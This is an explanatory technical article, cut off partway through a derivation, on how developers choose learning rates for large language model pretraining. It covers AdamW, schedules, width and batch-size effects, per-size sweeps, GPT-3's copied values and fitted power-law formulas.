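# Choosing the learning rate for large language models: per-size tuning, fitted formulas, muP and rewinding after loss spikes

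## What the learning rate does and why the best value changes with scale

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights of a neural network. A large language model is such a network, usually a transformer, which is a stack of layers that pass vectors from one to the next. Its developers start from random weights and adjust them over many thousands of steps, until the model predicts text well. If the learning rate is too low, the run ends before the weights have moved far enough. If it is too high, the steps overshoot, and training can break down. The best value shifts as models get wider and deeper and as runs get longer, and for the largest models a full search by trial and error costs too much.

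### One training step

A language model trains on one batch of text at a time, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). A guide by the research group EleutherAI and the chip company Cerebras divides the work on each batch into three operations. In the forward pass, the model predicts every next token, and comparing these predictions with the real text gives the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Then the optimizer, the rule for updating weights, changes each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

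The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. Language models mostly train with AdamW, which was still the most common choice when Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, surveyed the field. AdamW extends an earlier optimizer, which Kingma and Ba described in *Adam* (2014). For a weight $w$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, the update is:

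$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad \hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$$

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}, \qquad \hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\, w_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, often 0.9 and 0.95 for language models, set how slowly old gradients fade from these averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing $m$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ at step $t$ corrects this and gives $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{v}$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$.

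Under Adam, the learning rate is roughly the furthest that any weight can move in one step, as Kingma and Ba pointed out. This follows from the fraction in the last line. If a weight's gradient stays about the same from step to step, the fraction is close to 1 or −1. If the gradient keeps changing sign, positive and negative values cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, so the fraction is close to 0. Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change the fraction, because the factor cancels. Initial weights in language models often have a typical size of 0.02, so at a learning rate of 0.001 a weight with a steady gradient could double in about twenty steps.

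The term $\lambda w$ is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step. It had usually been added to the gradient, where Adam's rescaling made it weaker for weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, put it outside the fraction. Two versions of their method are now in use. The formula above matches *AdamW* in PyTorch, a widely used software library. It shrinks each weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$, so halving the learning rate also halves the decay. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, the peak learning rate does not multiply $\lambda$, so changing it leaves the decay the same. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that the original version made the final loss less sensitive to the learning rate.

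### Schedules and the peak rate

The learning rate usually changes during a run, according to a schedule. A model's "learning rate" normally means the peak, the highest value in the schedule.

Almost every schedule starts with warmup, in which the learning rate rises linearly from around zero to its peak. Wortsman and colleagues used 5,000 warmup steps out of 100,000. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) argues that warmup can help only by making early updates smaller, because the learning rate only scales the update. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) showed in experiments across several architectures and datasets that the main benefit, by far, is that networks can tolerate higher peak rates than they could without warmup.

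After warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. The final rate is commonly a tenth of the peak, according to *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), and sometimes zero. A constant schedule holds the peak to the end. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the peak for most of the run, then lowers the rate, typically over about the last 20% of training.

Cosine was the standard for years, but its curve depends on the total number of steps, so the developer must fix the length of the run in advance. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, note that a run resumed after its cosine curve has ended does worse than one planned for the full length. With warmup-stable-decay, a developer can go back to any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's running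 averages) from the stable phase and either continue or start the decay. This also reduces the compute needed for experiments. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, started a separate decay phase from each of many checkpoints to obtain final losses for runs of 5 billion to 100 billion tokens without training each one from the beginning.

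The best peak learning rate depends on the schedule. In tests on a small model, *IMU-1* (2026) matched the cosine schedule's training loss of 3.125 with warmup-stable-decay, but held the stable phase at only 55% of the cosine peak. A lower value makes sense because a cosine run spends little time near its peak, while a warmup-stable-decay run spends most of its time there. The matching run used a 20% decay phase. A 10% decay ended at 3.234, which is oddly worse than no decay at all (3.188) and suggests that noise accounts for part of these differences, so the match should be treated with some caution.

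### How the final loss depends on the rate

To find the best peak rate, a developer runs a sweep, which is a set of otherwise identical runs at different rates. The rates usually go up by a constant factor, because the ratio between two rates matters, not the difference. Yang and colleagues doubled the rate from one run to the next. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Zhou, Xing and colleagues tried seven values between 0.00008 and 0.002 on models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters (weights). The best rate in the AdamW sweep for a 130-million-parameter model in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) was 0.008, well above that range, but the two sets of runs differed in much besides size.

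A plot of final loss against the logarithm of the rate gives a valley. On the left, where the rate is too low, the loss rises gradually: the model still learns, only more slowly. On the right it rises gently at first and then shoots up, because training becomes unstable. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, describe this asymmetry and work with logarithms partly because they make the bottom of the valley more symmetric. Near the bottom a parabola fits well, and Zhou and colleagues use one:

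$$L(\eta) = L_{\min} + C\,(\log \eta - \log \eta^*)^2$$

where $\eta^*$ is the best rate, $L_{\min}$ the loss it gives and $C$ the steepness of the valley. On this formula an error by a factor of four costs four times as much as an error by a factor of two, in either direction. Further to the right the parabola stops being a guide. An overestimate can cost the whole run, and an underestimate of the same size only some quality.

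People who trained early transformers knew that training could collapse if the learning rate was set too high. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a study of translation models, found that training collapsed at a rate of 0.30 (in the units of its training software), not far above the default of 0.20. At 0.01, the model learned notably more slowly than at the default. The highest usable rate also depended on warmup. A rate of 1.0 worked with 60,000 warmup steps, but with 40,000 the run broke down within an hour.

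One form of instability is the loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss that may fade by itself. Another is divergence, in which the loss climbs and does not recover, or the numbers overflow and the software returns "not a number" instead of a loss. A spike can end in divergence, but divergence can also develop slowly without a spike, and Wortsman and colleagues studied the slow kind.

The boundary between learning rates that train and those that diverge is also irregular. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports on a tiny transformer trained at 56 learning rates with each of three random seeds. With one seed, every learning rate from 2.04 upward diverged. With another, a run at 1.68 diverged but a run at 2.47 trained. These runs used plain gradient descent, so the values don't carry over to AdamW, but the results are a reason to distrust a single successful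 run near the boundary.

Larger models tend to diverge at lower learning rates, as Wortsman and colleagues found when they trained models of different sizes at rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. The main cause was a known weakness in the attention layers, and changing the architecture to normalize part of their input removed most of it. With that change, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained even at a rate of 0.3, but the average penalty for a badly chosen rate still increased with model size.

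### Why width matters: one linear layer

Width is the length of the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers. Much of the computation happens in linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum of all $n$ inputs:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

Suppose every input $x_j$ has size about 1. Developers commonly draw the initial weights at random with variance $1/n$. The terms of the sum then have random signs and mostly cancel, so $y$ also has size about 1, however wide the layer is.

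Now take one step with Adam, which moves every weight by about $\eta$. The directions of these moves are anything but random. The gradient for $w_j$ is the input $x_j$ times a factor that all the weights of this output share, so the sign of each move follows the sign of its input (or, for all of them together, the opposite sign). When the layer next receives a similar input, the changes add up instead of cancelling:

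$$\Delta y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta w_j\, x_j \approx \pm\,\eta\, n$$

With a rate of 0.001 and a width of 1,000, the output changes by about 1, which is as large as the output itself. At a width of 4,000, the same rate changes it by about 4. To bring the change back to about 1, the rate must fall to a quarter of its value, 0.00025. In general, the layer's rate should be proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the width.

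The argument depends on the moves being aligned with the inputs. If the two were unrelated, the terms would partly cancel and the change would grow only with the square root of $n$, to about 0.03 at the smaller width and 0.06 at the larger. Real batches mix many examples, so alignment is never perfect, and Kosson and colleagues found that strong alignment lasts only briefly at the start of training.

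EleutherAI trained two-layer models of several widths for ten steps each, and at every step the size of the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) grew in proportion to width. In a longer test on 33 million tokens, the best learning rate also shifted with width.

Both tests used the standard parametrization, meaning the usual random initialization and one learning rate for all layers. Papers disagree on whether this definition includes scaling the learning rate with width. EleutherAI keeps the rate the same at every width unless someone retunes it. Kalra and Barkeshli include a division by the width $n$ and tune only the constant that is divided. A best rate that falls with width in one convention can therefore look nearly constant in the other.

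Using one learning rate for all layers also means that a rate lowered to suit the linear layers of a wider model is needlessly low for the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. The embedding layer looks up a row of a table instead of computing a sum, so the same rate does not change its output more in a wider model. muP, a set of scaling rules for each layer, corrects this mismatch, among other things.

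### Depth, token horizon and batch size

Models grow in depth as well as width. Updates to earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones, so changes can build up across the layers of a deeper model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the loss's sensitivity to the learning rate increased faster with depth than with width.

The best learning rate also depends on the token horizon, the total number of tokens a run trains on. Yang and colleagues found that longer runs need lower rates, as did Zhou and colleagues. A rate chosen by a sweep on short runs therefore tends to be too high for a long run, even for the same model.

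Longer runs may also be less sensitive to the learning rate. In *Time Transfer* (2024), the extra loss from missing the best rate by a given factor shrank by up to half each time the token budget quadrupled, most clearly at batch sizes of about one and four million tokens. Wortsman and colleagues saw no meaningful change in sensitivity between 50,000 and 200,000 steps. Their measure averages over a thousandfold range of rates, including some near the point where loss rises sharply, so the two results are compatible. The loss curve can flatten around the best rate while that point stays the same.

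Batch size affects the best learning rate because a larger batch averages the gradient over more text, which makes it less noisy. A larger batch also means fewer steps for the same number of tokens. A developer who changes the batch size therefore usually has to retune the learning rate.

### One run at full size

Sweeping learning rates on the target model, the one the developer needs a rate for, is usually impractical. Dremov and colleagues remark that such training runs "are often only performed once", and the stable phase alone can last for weeks or months. A sweep of seven rates at full size would require seven complete runs, of which the developer would keep one. Small sweeps can also take substantial compute. The experiments of Yang and colleagues, on models of at most 707 million parameters, occupied 16 Nvidia H200 processors for about two months, including interruptions.

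Developers therefore infer the rate from smaller runs, which use either a smaller model or fewer tokens. Some tune each model size separately as far as their budget allows, or copy a published value for a similar size. Others fit a formula to the best rates from small runs and extrapolate to the target, as OpenAI did in 2020. With muP, developers tune the rate on a narrow proxy model and transfer it to the wide target using rules that rescale it for each layer. With any of these methods, the loss can still spike partway through a run. Teams then often rewind by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the spike, sometimes with a lower rate or without the batches that came just before it.

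## Tuning each model size separately or copying published values

The most direct way to find a learning rate is to run a separate sweep for each model size. This requires no rule for how the best rate changes with scale, and the result already reflects the architecture, data, optimizer and batch size in use.

A rule based only on parameter count can miss differences between model designs. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested three learning rates at each of three model sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, it used 0.0006 for most designs, but two designs with a different arrangement of normalization layers trained more stably at 0.0003.

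Separate sweeps also make comparisons fairer. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that carrying settings over from one method to another can put the baseline at a disadvantage. Allen-Zhu ran a separate learning-rate search for every model in the study, which compares architectures at up to 8 billion parameters. The plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher on average than a baseline that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, a gain Allen-Zhu attributes to the tuning.

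### The procedure

A sweep usually starts from a plausible rate, often a published one. For a 350-million-parameter model, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, started from 0.0003 and trained at a quarter, half, one, two and four times that value. They then added rates halfway between the best one and its two neighbours, and repeated this step once. They fitted a parabola and took the rate at its lowest point as the best.

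Three rates spaced by a factor of two are enough to calculate that point by hand:

$$\log_2 \eta^* = \log_2 \eta_0 + \frac{L_- - L_+}{2\,(L_- - 2L_0 + L_+)}$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the middle rate and $L_0$ its final loss, while $L_-$ and $L_+$ are the losses at half and double that rate. *Depth Memory* (2026) lists suitable numbers for an ordinary transformer:

| Model and token horizon | Loss at 0.0005 | Loss at 0.001 | Loss at 0.002 | Bottom of the parabola |
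|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M parameters, 50B tokens | 2.5627 | 2.5441 | 2.5465 | 0.0013 |
| 1.5B parameters, 100B tokens | 2.2554 | 2.2496 | 2.2633 | 0.0009 |

The middle rate had the lowest loss at both sizes, which suggests that the best rate stayed the same. But the best rate estimated from the parabolas was about a third lower for the larger model, which also trained on twice as many tokens. A parabola can fit the losses at any three rates exactly, so three runs can't show whether it was the right curve to use.

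More runs improve the estimate, but the benefit is small. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested eight learning rates and refitted the parabola to every smaller subset. With three points, the estimated best rate was off by 3.7% to 8.1% on average, compared with the fit to all eight. The estimated lowest loss was off by at most 0.14%, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Random seeds matter about as little. When Bjorck and colleagues repeated a three-rate sweep with three seeds, their estimates of the best rate ranged from 0.00055 to 0.00058. These figures hold only where a parabola fits well. Yang and colleagues found that their losses rose faster below the best rate than above it, and used a cubic curve instead.

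A poor choice of grid or score can distort the result of a sweep more than noise does. If the lowest loss is at the edge of the grid, the best rate may be outside it, and the developer has to extend the sweep. The developer also has to let the runs finish their decay phase before comparing them. According to *Progressive Residual Warmup*, lower rates tend to lead while the rate is constant, and higher ones catch up during the decay.

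Validation loss may also be the wrong score for choosing a learning rate. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) tried four rates for continuing to train a model on mostly Indic text. Loss on similar text was lowest at 0.0001, but the score on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, was highest at 0.00001. The paper chose the lower rate to preserve the model's English.

The developer repeats all this for each model size and, strictly speaking, for each token horizon. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reduced the number of runs by trying six rates at the shortest horizon and then only lower ones at each longer horizon. For a 60-million-parameter model, the chosen rate fell from 0.001 at 200 tokens per parameter to 0.0003 at 3,200.

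### What a sweep costs

A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and in about twice as many operations in the backward pass. The estimate leaves out part of the work in the attention layers.

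Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes $6 \times 10^9 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so a sweep of six learning rates, with one run for each, takes $7.2 \times 10^{20}$. With 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the parameter and token counts are each 100 times larger. One run then takes $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the sweep takes $7.2 \times 10^{24}$, which is 10,000 times as many as for the smaller model.

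Allen-Zhu reports that training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens took about 40,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, or roughly $100,000. At the same cost per operation, the small sweep would cost about $1,500 and the large one about $15 million. The compute for the large sweep would also be enough to train a single model with 245 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. A developer with that budget would normally prefer the bigger model to a slightly better learning rate for the smaller one.

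Teams therefore cut back on sweeps as models grow. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range first and then trained each model in full at only its two or three best rates. At 8 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu used a second run to try another learning rate instead of another random seed, since this would also show whether a finding held up. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) swept the rate for its smaller models but set it to 0.00015 without a sweep for its largest, at 2.7 billion parameters. *SwaFlow* (2026) used a coarse sweep only to rule out values of the wrong order of magnitude. It settled on 0.0006 at 150 million parameters and 0.0003 at every size from 500 million to 3 billion, and warns against interpolating between them.

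### Sweeping on shorter runs

A cheaper option is to sweep the learning rate on the full-size target model with fewer tokens. Six runs, each on a tenth of the tokens, cost 60% as much as one full run, or about $1.5 million in the example above. These runs use the target model's exact architecture and width, and differ only in the number of training tokens. Each short run needs its own complete learning rate schedule.

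The result is biased upward. Bjorck and colleagues measured the bias on a 7-billion-parameter model with the architecture of Llama 1, Meta's 2023 model. The best rate was 0.00034 for 25 billion tokens, 0.00028 for 50 billion and 0.00023 for 100 billion. Extrapolating to the 1 trillion tokens Meta trained on gave 0.000115. Meta had used 0.0003, about what a sweep on 25 to 50 billion tokens would have given. Bjorck and colleagues estimated that this raised the loss by at most 0.027, though their best rate for 1 trillion tokens is extrapolated from runs at most a tenth as long.

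For models of 760 million parameters or more, they found that the best rate falls roughly as $D^{-0.32}$. A sweep at a tenth of the horizon would then overestimate it by a factor of $10^{0.32}$, or about 2.1. The developer can divide by that factor, but would then be relying on the kind of scaling rule that a direct sweep avoids.

Warmup-stable-decay schedules let a sweep measure how the best learning rate changes with training length. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) tested six rates at each of four model sizes, from 2 billion to 16 billion parameters, and started a decay phase at five points along each run. This gave a best rate for several training lengths at each size. Results were discarded where the fitted parabola was too flat to locate the minimum reliably.

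### Copying the GPT-3 values

Many teams have avoided sweeps by copying published values. The most influential set comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper lists a learning rate and batch size for eight models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers measured gradient noise to guide their choice of batch size. Their only comment on the learning rates is that larger models need smaller ones.

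Two later families of open models reused the list. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's models, which were meant to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. They largely kept its settings, in part "to reduce risk of training instabilities". *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes EleutherAI's models, which were designed for research on how language models develop during training and also largely follow GPT-3.

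| Parameters | GPT-3 rate | GPT-3 batch (tokens) | OPT rate | OPT batch (tokens) | Pythia rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.0006 | 0.5M | 0.0006 | 0.5M | 0.0006 |
| 350M | 0.0003 | 0.5M | 0.0003 | 0.5M | 0.0003 |
| 760M | 0.00025 | 0.5M | – | – | – |
| 1.3B | 0.0002 | 1M | 0.0002 | 1M | 0.0002 |
| 2.7B | 0.00016 | 1M | 0.00016 | 1M | 0.00016 |
| 6.7B | 0.00012 | 2M | 0.00012 | 2M | 0.00012 |
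| 13B | 0.0001 | 2M | 0.0001 | 4M | 0.00012 |
| 175B | 0.00006 | 3.2M | 0.00012 | 2M | – |

The Pythia models have slightly different names (the first is Pythia 160M), and the largest has 12 billion parameters. Pythia also includes a 70-million-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.001 and a 1-billion-parameter model with a rate of 0.0003. OPT also has models with 30 billion and 66 billion parameters, trained at rates of 0.0001 and 0.00008.

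OPT's learning rates match GPT-3's at all six shared sizes up to 13 billion parameters. At 175 billion, Meta used twice GPT-3's rate and a smaller batch. The loss diverged several times, and Meta recovered by lowering the rate and restarting from earlier checkpoints. This doesn't prove that the doubled rate caused the divergences, but Meta could no longer rely on GPT-3's example at this size.

Pythia departed from GPT-3 mainly in its batch size, which was 2 million tokens for every model, four times GPT-3's value for the smallest models. Biderman and colleagues saw no convergence problems, and their models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. These results show that the copied learning rates were usable at the larger batch size, but not that they were the best. The team had put consistency across model sizes ahead of performance.

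### What a copied value carries with it

A published learning rate applies to a particular batch size, token horizon and architecture. Larger batches generally need higher rates, as Bjorck and colleagues confirmed by doubling the batch size of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Matching the published batch size has become harder. According to *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), most recent open models change their batch size during training, usually in steps.

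The token horizon was a minor concern for OPT and Pythia because their schedules, like GPT-3's, covered about 300 billion tokens. Others have copied GPT-3's rates for runs of very different lengths. Bjorck and colleagues tested a 350-million-parameter model with GPT-3's dimensions and found that the best rate was about 0.0006 for 50 billion tokens and 0.00024 for 400 billion. GPT-3's rate of 0.0003 for that size looks reasonable for 300 billion tokens but is only half the best value for 50 billion. The comparison is approximate because the data and some details of the architecture differed from GPT-3's.

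A change in architecture can make a copied rate unusable. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) took a rate of 0.0003 from earlier models, including Pythia and OPT. The rate worked for a 24-layer model with 570 million parameters. With the same number of parameters arranged in 40 layers, some runs had loss spikes, so the paper used 0.0001 for all runs of that shape.

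Which model a developer copies also matters. The same study notes that Llama 3 used 0.0003 at 8 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3 used 0.00012 at 6.7 billion. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) follows a public recipe by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, and lists a single rate of 0.0006 for models from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, this is almost four times the rate GPT-3 used for a model of similar size. Such choices may do little harm in a study of how models reproduce text, but they matter more when a study compares the losses of different sizes.

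### How uneven tuning distorted a scaling law

A scaling study trains many small models and extrapolates from them to large ones. If the settings suit some sizes better than others, the extrapolation will be wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced a well-known disagreement largely to this problem.

The disagreement was about how to divide compute between model size and data. Both sides expected the best model size to grow as $C^a$, where $C$ is the compute budget. Researchers at OpenAI estimated $a$ at 0.88 in 2020, and researchers at DeepMind estimated it at about 0.5 in 2022. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 7.6 times as large under the first estimate and 3.2 times as large under the second. The OpenAI result influenced the size of GPT-3, which trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.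 DeepMind's result implies about 20 tokens per parameter.

Porian and colleagues approximated OpenAI's set-up with 16 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing after another on two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent $a$ on RefinedWeb | Exponent $a$ on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of OpenAI's result | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 | 0.699 |
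| Warmup matched to model size | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Batch size, learning rate and $\beta_2$ set for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The first correction changes how compute is counted, and the second concerns tuning. OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every size, so at small budgets the best runs ended before the warmup did or soon after. Porian and colleagues instead used as many warmup tokens as the model had parameters. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the final loss but hardly changed the exponent, although DeepMind's researchers had suspected that the decay explained the discrepancy with OpenAI's results.

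The last correction replaced settings that had been the same for every model: a learning rate of 0.003, a batch of 256 sequences (about half a million tokens) and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95. The tuned values were 0.013, 20 sequences and 0.99 for the smallest model, and 0.0024, 640 sequences and 0.95 for the largest. The shared learning rate was therefore less than a quarter of the tuned value for the smallest model and slightly above it for the largest.

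The large batch had allowed the small-budget runs only a few hundred steps. Smaller models could process more tokens within the same budget and so took more steps, which made them look better than they should have. The estimated best size was therefore too low at small budgets and rose too steeply as the budget grew. Because the three settings changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. Porian and colleagues emphasize the batch size. They also found that $\beta_2$ had to be higher for small batches, where the squared gradients are noisier.

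Porian and colleagues found these values by making 642 runs on six models of up to 221 million parameters, then used fitted curves to set the learning rate and batch size for the other models. At 901 million parameters, none of 12 alternative combinations of learning rate and batch size did better than the predicted one. The sweep took $2.04 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about a third more than one of the constant-rate scaling experiments that used its results. They concluded that sweeping only models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with about a fourteenth of the compute.

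## Predicting the learning rate from a fitted formula

A developer can fit a formula to the best learning rates of several small models and use it to predict the rate for a model that is too large to sweep. Porian and colleagues extrapolated only from 221 million parameters to 901 million. Developers of large models usually have to extrapolate much further in model size, and often to training runs with many more tokens.

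### OpenAI's rule of thumb

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an early formula of this kind in an appendix:

$$\eta(N) \approx 0.003239 - 0.0001395\,\log N$$

Here $N$ is the number of non-embedding parameters. The OpenAI researchers had found that larger models needed a lower learning rate to avoid diverging, and they used the formula as a rule of thumb for most of their runs. It therefore describes rates that kept training stable, which may not be the rates that give the lowest loss.

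They also seemed to consider the exact value unimportant. They compared many schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and found that the choice hardly mattered, as long as the rate was not too low and did not fall too quickly. The differences in loss were about as large as the variation between repeated runs, roughly 0.05. Bjorck and colleagues later estimated that Llama 1's high learning rate could have raised its loss by at most 0.027, just over half that amount.

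The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm, but the results show which one its developers meant:

| Non-embedding parameters | Rate with natural logarithm | Rate with base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.00067 | 0.0021 |
| 1 billion | 0.00035 | 0.0020 |
| 10 billion | 0.000027 | 0.0018 |
| 12 billion | about 0 | 0.0018 |

Kaplan and colleagues warned that the formula breaks down above $10^{10}$ parameters. With natural logarithms it does exactly that. The rate reaches zero at

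$$N = e^{0.003239/0.0001395} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{10}$$

and is negative for anything larger. With base-10 logarithms the rate would barely change over this range and would reach zero only at about $10^{23}$ parameters, so the warning would make no sense.

They expected that the formula could be improved, and noted that it leaves out model width and target loss. The best rate might depend on width, probably through the scale of the initial weights. It also depends on the target loss: a run that continues almost to convergence may need a lower rate to avoid diverging, while a short run may be able to use a higher one. They had not tried higher rates on short runs. Later work confirmed both suspicions. The effect of width is the subject of muP, and the target loss is closely tied to the token horizon.

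The rule fails for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. At 1.3 billion parameters, it gives a learning rate of about 0.00031, the same order of magnitude as the 0.0002 GPT-3 used. At 175 billion parameters, it gives −0.00037, which would make the model worse with every step, while GPT-3 used 0.00006.

### Why later formulas are power laws

The trouble lies in the shape of the curve. Each tenfold increase in parameters subtracts the same amount, about 0.00032, and repeated subtraction always reaches zero in the end. A power law multiplies instead:

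$$\eta^*(N, D) = c\,N^{-\alpha} D^{-\beta}$$

where $D$ is the token horizon. Each tenfold increase in $N$ now multiplies the best rate by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$, so the rate shrinks but stays positive. GPT-3's published rates follow this pattern roughly. They fall by a factor of 10 while the parameter count rises by a factor of 1,400, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.32.

Power laws are also easy to fit. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

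$$\log \eta^* = \log c - \alpha \log N - \beta \log D$$

which is linear in the unknowns, so ordinary regression finds them. But convenience is not evidence. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind simply assume the power-law form, and Yang and colleagues found that the true relation curves even on logarithmic axes.

### Four formulas

In its 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM, the Chinese company DeepSeek predicted the learning rate from training compute, $C$, alone. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) gives the formulas as $0.3118\,C^{-0.125}$ for the best learning rate and $0.292\,C^{0.3271}$ for the best batch size. Ten times the compute lowers the learning rate by a quarter and roughly doubles the batch size. Across all of DeepSeek's scaling experiments, according to the survey, compute ranged from $10^{17}$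 to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

Bjorck and colleagues fitted the best learning rate as a power law in both model size and number of training tokens. They used models of 760 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 25 billion to 200 billion tokens (at most 100 billion for the largest), with a batch size of half a million tokens in every run. They tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter model from their Llama 1 experiments, which they had kept out of the fit. It explained 97.8% of the variance in that model's best learning rates, even though the model had a different architecture from the others.

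Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company StepFun trained about 3,700 models for *Predictable Scale*, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 processors. For each combination of model size and token horizon, they tried up to eight learning rates and eight batch sizes together, since the best value of one depends on the other. They fitted their learning-rate formula, the "Step Law", to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. A companion formula gives the best batch size, which depends on the token horizon but not on the model.

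The company Poolside fitted the fourth formula for the models in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. In this formula, $N$ counts only the active parameters, those that a given token uses.

| Company | Best learning rate | Range of the experiments | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
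| DeepSeek | $0.3118\,C^{-0.125}$ | $10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations | Own formula, grows with $C$ |
| Microsoft | $0.00155\,N^{-0.23} D^{-0.32}$, with $N$ and $D$ in billions | 0.76B to 2.7B parameters, 25B to 200B tokens | Fixed at 0.5M tokens |
| StepFun | $1.79\,N^{-0.713} D^{0.307}$ | 60M to 1B parameters, 2B to 100B tokens | Own formula, $0.58\,D^{0.571}$ |
| Poolside | $10^{4.488}\,N^{-0.4639} D^{-0.2661}$ | 0.3B to 2.2B active parameters, 30B to 480B tokens | Fixed at 8M tokens |

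Anyone who uses such a formula has to check its units, because Microsoft's takes counts in billions and the other three take plain counts. Zhou and colleagues published a fifth formula, $38.4588\,N^{-0.2219} D^{-0.3509}$. With plain counts, it gives about 0.000035 for 4 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens. That is less than half the lowest rate in their own sweep, so the constant must assume some other unit. The exponents don't depend on the unit, and they are close to Microsoft's.

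### Why the exponents disagree

The formulas disagree most strikingly about the token horizon. Microsoft's and Poolside's lower the learning rate for longer runs, while StepFun's raises it. The main reason is that Microsoft and Poolside kept the batch size fixed across run lengths, while StepFun used the best batch size for each length, which grows with the horizon. Larger batches need higher learning rates.

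For optimizers like Adam, the usual rule is that the best rate grows with the square root of the batch size. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, derived this rule from a known bound on how well a run can do. They used a family of simplified optimizers that includes a close relative of Adam. For a run on $D$ tokens with batch size $B$, the bound is roughly

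$$\frac{c_1 B}{\eta D} + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{B}} + c_3\,\eta$$

The number of steps is $D/B$, so the first term is the progress that the run fails to make because its steps are too few or too small. The second term comes from noise in the gradient. The third is the price of large steps, which overshoot. Only the first and third terms contain the learning rate. One falls and the other rises as $\eta$ increases, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

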